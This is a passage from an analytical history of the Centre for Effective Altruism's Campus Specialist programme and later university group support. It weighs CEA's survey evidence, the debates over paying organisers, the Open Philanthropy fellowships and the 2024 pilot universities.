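CEA kept the two programmes it thought it was running better. In the closure post, it cited a rating of 9.1 out of 10 for the University Group Accelerator Program, which gave new student groups regular calls, a model timetable, help with publicity and a stipend for organisers. For its grants to city and national groups, it cited a rise in net promoter score from +28 to +65. This score is the percentage of users who give 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who give 6 or less.

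The accelerator's rating was based on fewer groups than the closure post suggests. CEA reported it alongside the figure of 32 supported groups, but according to Rothman and Gledhill, it came from the autumn pilot, which had seven. CEA had described the pilot as being for groups outside the focus universities, but two of the seven were at focus universities, Berkeley and Georgetown, so the successful programme and the disappointing one weren't entirely separate.

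The ratings are not comparable either, because CEA asked accelerator participants how likely they were to recommend a whole programme, but asked the experienced organisers how useful they had found each of 13 services. CEA also asked people how likely they were to recommend its summer 2021 events for potential organisers at focus universities. The eight-week fellowship scored 8.1, the American retreat 8.5 and the British retreat 9.0. On this kind of question, the focus-university team did nearly as well as the accelerator.

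The scores also depended on who was answering. A student starting a new group has little to compare CEA's help with, whereas an organiser at Stanford could call on several experienced people. CEA noticed that earlier-stage groups in its January survey rated everyone's support more highly, and concluded that outsiders could help such groups more. That may be a good reason to work with new groups, but it also means part of the accelerator's advantage came from which groups used it.

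CEA's other evidence was more persuasive. The accelerator's seven pilot groups had helped 105 students complete an introductory course, and Rothman and Gledhill could name a few further steps that new organisers had taken, including one pledge to give to charity and three places at Lightcone's winter retreat. The manager of the city and national grants first called 22 grantees to ask what they needed. He then held about 45 calls a quarter, ran a well-reviewed retreat and helped with hiring in nine places, and grantees' opinion of the programme improved sharply. CEA had no evidence about careers from either programme, but both were getting visible results from changes it could make quickly.

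Both programmes later did well on the same measures. The accelerator mentored 208 organisers in 2022, and organisers rated the city and national programme 5.8 out of 7. Even so, in March 2026 Naomi N announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that CEA was moving the second programme's grant decisions to EA Funds, another part of CEA, and ending most non-financial help, such as calls and check-ins. CEA was again narrowing its focus. It wanted programmes it could scale up, and its best city and national groups worked too differently for it to derive a standard model from them.

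Naomi N also reported that the large majority of the programme's impact had come through the grants, although some grantees had asked for more guidance. One commenter wondered whether CEA was undervaluing encouragement and accountability because they are hard to measure. CEA had thus twice kept money going to professional organisers while withdrawing its staff support, first at the focus universities and then in the programme it had once presented as the better one.

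### What the head of groups would have done differently

The head of groups drew three lessons in the closure post. The first was to serve one set of group leaders very well before taking on another. Serving three sets had meant spending a lot of time on hiring and too little at the focus universities.

The second was to leave the team some spare capacity. Demand for basic support at focus universities had more than tripled in a year, and the team was growing just to keep up with the calls, applications and retreats that organisers had come to expect. This left little time for trying anything new. CEA's reputation also led people to rely on its services, which made them hard to drop. The 200 calls were part of the problem, because they took up time in which staff might have found out that experienced organisers valued other things more than calls.

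The third lesson was to get feedback sooner. Hiring for a Campus Centre took six months, so CEA could go that long before learning anything about how the job worked. The head of groups thought the team could have interviewed group leaders earlier and tested simpler versions of its services. The team had started doing so in 2022.

The red-teaming critique quoted this passage as a sign that CEA still struggled to design programmes it could evaluate. But the head of groups wanted to know quickly whether organisers liked a service, while the critic wanted to know whether it changed anything. The critic endorsed Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's suggestion to compare groups' results, such as the number of members going on to jobs in the movement, in the years before and after they first got a salaried organiser.

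CEA replied to the critique that such studies probably wouldn't change its mind about whether group support was worth doing, because it already had strong enough evidence, such as Open Philanthropy's survey. It preferred to improve its programmes through interviews, case studies and repeated small changes, as a young company does before settling on a product. It argued that experiments work better where outcomes are clear and the setting is simpler.

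That is a reasonable case for using user interviews to improve a retreat, but it doesn't settle whether a full-time specialist is worth hiring. Open Philanthropy's survey asked people about everything that had influenced their careers, and the student groups they credited had probably helped most of them before CEA began to pay organisers. A comparison across the focus universities would have been crude because there were only 17 groups, each with few students, and organisers had chosen where to work. Still, CEA had much of what it needed for a first attempt, since it was already collecting two years of figures on highly engaged students and seven of the groups had just gained funded organisers.

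### "Not a signal about impact"

CEA said that the closure was not a signal about impact and that it was as excited as before about building groups at focus universities. Its evidence is consistent with this, because none of it measured impact. CEA asked organisers in surveys whether they liked the support they got, and an organiser can find a weekly call useless and still run an excellent group. Few if any of the January respondents could have been recruited through the public drive, which had begun only the month before. No specialist had been in the job long enough for anyone to judge the work by students' later careers.

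For the same reason, the closure isn't evidence that the work was valuable. CEA published only one comparison of impact that spring. Six days before the closure, Rothman and Gledhill reported in a line of their update that an internal analysis had suggested one of CEA's strongest city and national groups, in Israel, had an impact comparable to the Oxford group's. CEA didn't publish the analysis or mention it in the closure post. If the analysis was right, CEA could expect to do as much good through some of its other groups as at a leading focus university, which would be a reason to change priorities even if campus work was going well.

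In April 2022, CEA called its support for advanced university groups "good but not excellent". It was harsher in its review of the year, where it listed its attempts to support top university groups under "product failures". It said that they "didn't pay off as we hoped" and that it should have changed course more quickly, though it was pleased to have done so within a few months. The two statements are compatible if the first was about the value of campus groups and the second about CEA's way of helping them. But the April closure post alone gave a more favourable view of the programme than CEA held by the end of the year.

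## Organisers' accounts and the programmes that followed

### The applicants

Five days before applications for the Campus Specialist job closed, Aaron Scher, one of the applicants, posted a forecast on the EA Forum titled *Random journaling and my predictions*. He expected 20 to 50 people to apply, at least 20 of whom would do the job very well, and CEA to hire 8 to 12. That would leave about ten good candidates without a post, after a CEA conference talk had persuaded many people that they should organise full-time. Scher thought these candidates would do something much less useful for the next two years and that some would leave the movement, at least for a while. He put the chance of most of this happening at about two in three.

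Scher wanted CEA to hire more people. The job description had suggested that a specialist would move about ten people a year into high-impact careers, and he argued that five would be enough to justify the post. He guessed that the next ten best applicants could manage that, even at less prestigious universities. He thought the strongest objection was that the role was still an experiment. He also pointed out that, as an applicant, he stood to gain from more hiring.

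One reader replied that the rejected candidates might do less good for two years but not over their whole careers, since plenty of other jobs offer good training and management. The reader advised everyone to apply for some of those jobs too, and to think carefully if they got offers of both kinds. Scher agreed that the long-term effect was unclear, but added that the long term might not matter much if advanced AI came soon.

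Another applicant doubted that CEA would have so many good people to turn away. He expected more than 65 applications, but thought very few recent graduates combined entrepreneurial ability, charisma and a deep understanding of EA. The application window was short and many of the best organisers he knew already had jobs lined up, so he thought CEA might struggle to find more than about 12 suitable people. Scher guessed, based on the people he knew, that between a third and two-thirds of applicants had the necessary skills.

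CEA never published the number of applicants or offers, so it's impossible to say who was right.

### Whether organising helps a career

Some people had told the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that community building was a poor way to gain skills or improve one's prospects. CEA disagreed in the launch post and, as evidence, gave the first names of five former student organisers who had gone on to work in the movement.

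A commenter who liked the programme and agreed that organising can build skills objected that the list proved nothing. A large share of the people most involved in EA have organised a group at some point, so CEA could have found five successful ones even if organising had taught them nothing. CEA had not counted the organisers who didn't go on to such jobs. The commenter also saw obvious confounders, since people who are hard-working and enthusiastic about EA are more likely both to run a group and to get a good job in the movement. The commenter had done both, and thought that running a group had hardly contributed to getting the job.

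CEA conceded that it should have been more careful and said it planned to edit the post. The passage was still unchanged after CEA added a notice at the top saying that the programme had ended.

Joan Gass, one of CEA's leaders, gave a better argument in the same post. She said people recruiting for EA organisations constantly asked her to recommend group leaders. If employers treat organising as a sign of ability, it helps a person get hired whether or not it taught them anything. But these employers were within the movement, and CEA warned in the comments that the job might be a worse choice for someone entering a very competitive field elsewhere, where employers look for conventional marks of prestige.

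### The two fellowships

No one who held the Campus Specialist job appears to have given a public account of it, and CEA has not published what happened to the specialists' two-year terms. When CEA announced the closure, it invited organisers to email questions about how the change affected them, and directed those who wanted funding to two new Open Philanthropy fellowships.

The University Organizer Fellowship was the main replacement. It paid part-time and full-time organisers at any university and covered their groups' expenses. The groups could focus on EA, longtermism, rationality or other related topics. The Century Fellowship was more selective and offered at least $100,000 a year in funding for two years to people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy intended it partly for especially strong Campus Specialist applicants. It paid more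 than CEA had offered new graduates and didn't require them to work at a particular campus, but it was less suitable for applicants who cared most about global health or animal welfare.

An organiser at Oxford later reported that the University Organizer Fellowship paid graduates $60,000 to $95,000 a year in the United States and £35,800 to £55,900 in Britain. The pay was comparable to a specialist's, but organisers were again grantees and by default had no manager. CEA had created the specialist job partly to avoid that arrangement.

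### For and against paid organising

The surviving first-hand accounts come from organisers who were paid through other schemes. One of these, *My experience as a full-time EA community builder in NYC*, describes two years of work for the New York group, starting in July 2022 and funded by one of CEA's city grants. The organiser found the work "pretty great", with some difficulties.

The Oxford organiser, who had been in the job for a few months, argued that full-time organising at a top university could be an excellent first career step. Teaching the introductory course repeatedly makes organisers keep rethinking the basic ideas, and they can study a new subject during working hours by starting a reading group on it. The job is much broader than most entry-level jobs, because one or two people usually do everything from planning retreats to managing volunteers. Organisers also meet many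 senior people, who hear about it when an event goes well. The organiser thought the impact on students was valuable too, but advised people early in their careers to care more about what they would learn.

The organiser worried that all this might be a justification after the fact, and thought the job was wrong for most people. Some organisers found the overlap between their work and social lives draining. A few had burned out or left early, which the Oxford organiser blamed mainly on poor support.

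In the comments, a former researcher who later ran a talent-search organisation suspected that most people would learn more, and faster, in a specialised role at an established organisation with good mentors. The commenter had never organised a university group and was partly guessing. But the first reader made much the same point to Scher, and it was stronger under the new fellowship because fellows had no manager.

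A former president of Columbia's EA group, who had been paid as a student organiser, thought the pay did harm. Other students run their clubs unpaid, so paying EA organisers looks strange, and he was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it learned how much he earned. He also doubted that the pay achieved much. Most organisers he knew of came from wealthy families and would have put in nearly the same hours without it, and it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He proposed that Open Philanthropy pay only students who needed the money. If its exit survey showed that pay helped somewhat, it could instead cut the rate to something like $15 an hour, and if pay made no difference, it should stop paying organisers.

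The two organisers were largely writing about different jobs. A graduate who works full-time for a group needs a salary, and it isn't odd for a charity to pay one. The Columbia argument applies much better to part-time students. They made up most of the organisers CEA funded in autumn 2021, and CEA had planned to employ them as interns.

His other criticisms apply to both kinds of organiser. At the end of one introductory course, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing, and two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to attend conferences and advanced courses but didn't follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for newcomers from four universities and felt he had failed because nobody had been won over. One sympathetic commenter pointed out that it's much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who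 have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Another, who had worked on intensive reasoning workshops, said that staff there had deliberately avoided pushing any particular cause, and was alarmed that student retreats might be pushing one.

A full-time recruiter with a target of eight highly engaged people a year would probably feel this pressure more than a volunteer. In another forum discussion, an organiser argued that most student organisers should spend less than half of their EA time on marketing and the rest on building skills. Several readers agreed, and one thought that groups judged by how many highly engaged people they produce would drift towards marketing and recruit more marketers. Another reader thought two or three people, or perhaps one full-time recent graduate, should do the outreach while everyone else prepares for a career. That reader's reason was that someone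 working 15 hours a week on a group probably achieves more than three times as much as someone working five. This is a good argument for employing a specialist, provided that students also meet people who work on the problems themselves.

### The funding returns to CEA

In late 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it was handing its funding of EA student groups back to CEA and would stop accepting the groups' applications after 31 December. It explained that university groups take a lot of work to fund well, that it wanted to move small grants elsewhere, and that CEA's staff already knew the organisers through mentoring and retreats. It said it had been "an okay home" for the programme but wasn't set up to be an excellent one. CEA had given up the same work in 2022 for a similar reason.

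Open Philanthropy also stopped paying undergraduates to organise groups on any subject, which it called a difficult decision. It judged that paid organisers contributed more than unpaid ones, though the difference was "substantive, not enormous". But few other student societies paid undergraduates, and it didn't want organisers who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their pay as well. The usual rate by then was $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. In January 2025 it clarified that graduate students running groups outside EA could still receive stipends.

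One critic replied that if stipends are cost-effective, a funder that drops them to look frugal wastes money, and organisers would then have to explain to newcomers why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had made an exception for appearances. Another commenter answered that a student group's main job is to attract people to altruism, so if pay puts people off, that counts against the stipends, which might not have been cost-effective in the first place. That seems right in principle, but the commenters had no measure of how many students the stipends had put off.

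There was also some evidence in favour of paying organisers. In a comment on CEA's post about the transfer, a student who ran a group alone wrote that an Open Philanthropy grant was the most important thing that had allowed her to start it, since she couldn't have combined her studies, a job and the group. A second commenter guessed that few organisers were in this position. A third cited surveys in which 56% of full-time undergraduates in Britain and 43% of full-time students in the United States had paid work. By then several people, including the former Columbia president, had suggested some form of need-based pay, which would keep students who couldn't run groups without pay while removing most of the stipends he objected to. CEA's head of university groups agreed that some organisers probably depended on the money, and CEA said it would study the question and hoped to publish something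 by the summer of 2025.

CEA took on groups' expenses and set fixed guidelines for how much they could spend on particular items. Its earlier expense grants had been small. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it gave 52 groups a total of $122,077, or about $2,300 each, although it had told prospective specialists in 2021 that they might soon manage millions. One drawback of centralising the funding was that CEA couldn't pay any group grants in June and July 2025 because it was separating from its parent charity, Effective Ventures.

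Open Philanthropy continued to fund AI safety groups, which received most of the fellowship's remaining money, for a few more months. Later in 2025, it closed its university group programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that supports people entering that field. It hoped Kairos would help organisers more actively than it had. Open Philanthropy said both times that its view of the groups' value had not changed, as CEA had said in 2022.

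### The pilot universities

CEA had started working closely with top universities again before the funding came back. In July 2024 it began a pilot for 15 organisers from ten groups, which Joris and colleagues announced on 30 October. The groups were at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge, all of which had been focus universities in 2021. CEA left out the other seven focus universities from that year, including Hong Kong.

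CEA said the pilot incorporated lessons from the Campus Specialist programme, but didn't list them. The pilot's design suggests what some of them were. In 2021 CEA advertised a new full-time job before it knew which kinds of support organisers found useful. In 2024 it gave existing organisers an extended version of its standard mentoring, with an earlier start and a planning retreat, and surveyed them by September. It left the longer-term plan to a strategy lead it had not yet hired.

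| | Campus Specialist plan, 2021 | Pilot, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | 10 |
| Groups to reach the standard | At least 12 by 2024 | At least 10 by June 2027 |
| Annual target per group | 8 people starting careers on major problems | 8 new highly engaged people |
| Introductory course | No published number | 50 or more people finishing each year |
| Who runs the group | A team of full-time staff | Mainly student organisers, with CEA mentoring |
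| When organisers leave | Staff remain for several years | Students follow a documented handover |
| Subject | General EA or a single cause | General EA |

The main change was in staffing. In November 2021 the same ten universities had about 15 full-time-equivalent paid organisers. In 2024 CEA was mentoring 15 individuals there, and its target for each group had barely changed. To deal with students graduating, CEA also had them write down how the group worked before they left. This costs far less than a salary, but it only works if there is someone to hand over to.

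CEA also set a more specific purpose for the pilot groups, which were to be "principles-first" so that students could weigh causes against one another. This partly answers the Columbia criticism. CEA acknowledged that some organisers had been overzealous, but thought the movement was now "pretty far from that world".

In September, organisers gave the pilot 9.6 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. Sign-ups for introductory courses also seemed to be up at most of the groups. But CEA had received high recommendation scores for its focus-university events in 2021, shortly before it decided that its support at those universities wasn't good enough.

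*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported results for students in February 2026. Highly engaged members at the pilot groups rose from 36 in 2024 to 84 in 2025, and the number of people finishing an introductory course rose from 113 to 235. CEA gave these increases as 233% and 209%, but the correct figures are 133% and 108%. At the groups in CEA's lighter programme, highly engaged members rose from about 200 to about 275, an increase of just under 40%, so the pilot groups grew much faster, though from a low base.

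If there were still ten groups in 2025, they averaged 8.4 highly engaged members each. This does not show that they met the target early, because the target counts only new people each year, and some of the 84 had probably been among the previous year's 36. If all 36 were still there, the groups had added about five each. They averaged about 24 course graduates, less than half of the goal for 2026–27. CEA's "highly engaged" category also includes people who are only beginning to act on EA principles, so the figures are weak evidence about careers.

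Some of the growth came from groups recovering. *Building sustainable momentum*, a report by CEA's chief executive, Zach, and chief of staff, Oscar, listed the revival of several pilot groups in 2025, including Stanford's. The Stanford group of 2020 had been one of CEA's models for the pilot, but within about five years it needed reviving, as it had after its collapse in 2016.

### Full-time organisers since 2024

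By the end of 2024 CEA was funding only two full-time university organisers, although in 2021 it had thought that each of its focus universities could use at least two. It had taken both over from Open Philanthropy in summer 2024. It had no application form for new organisers and asked anyone interested to email. While recruiting the strategy lead, CEA's Uni Groups Team reported in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* that it had under three full-time equivalent staff, and it gave up two other programmes to concentrate on work such as the pilot.

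It is unclear whether CEA still pays any full-time campus organisers. In late November 2026, CEA's *Meet the team* listed four people in its groups team, two of them working on the pilot universities and none as a campus-based organiser. Organisers on grants wouldn't appear on a staff page, so CEA may still pay some. But in an early 2026 job advert, *Program Manager, Global Groups*, CEA described support for volunteer organisers as the key to growth, and said it hadn't yet perfected a way of providing this at scale. Its mentoring programme had reached 223 organisers in 50 countries the year before.

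A new organisation, the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), has taken up the idea of full-time staff. Its founders are Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, and Sarah Bluhm, a former member of CEA's university team. By June 2026 they were planning to concentrate on seven universities and possibly hire organisers who would each cover one or two of them. They offered groups up to $20,000 for expenses and wanted to judge groups by the quality of their discussions instead of by how many members they moved into particular jobs.

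They most wanted to find people at universities including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Columbia, which were all in CEA's pilot, and at large public universities such as Michigan and UCLA. They thought the groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale were thriving, but that many others on their longer list had only one to three committed members, and that some universities had no group. Reardon thought it "easily worth" paying for at least one full-time person at each university. He thought the difficulty was finding people with the judgment, sociability and drive to do the job. The second applicant had told Scher the same thing before the Campus Specialist programme closed.
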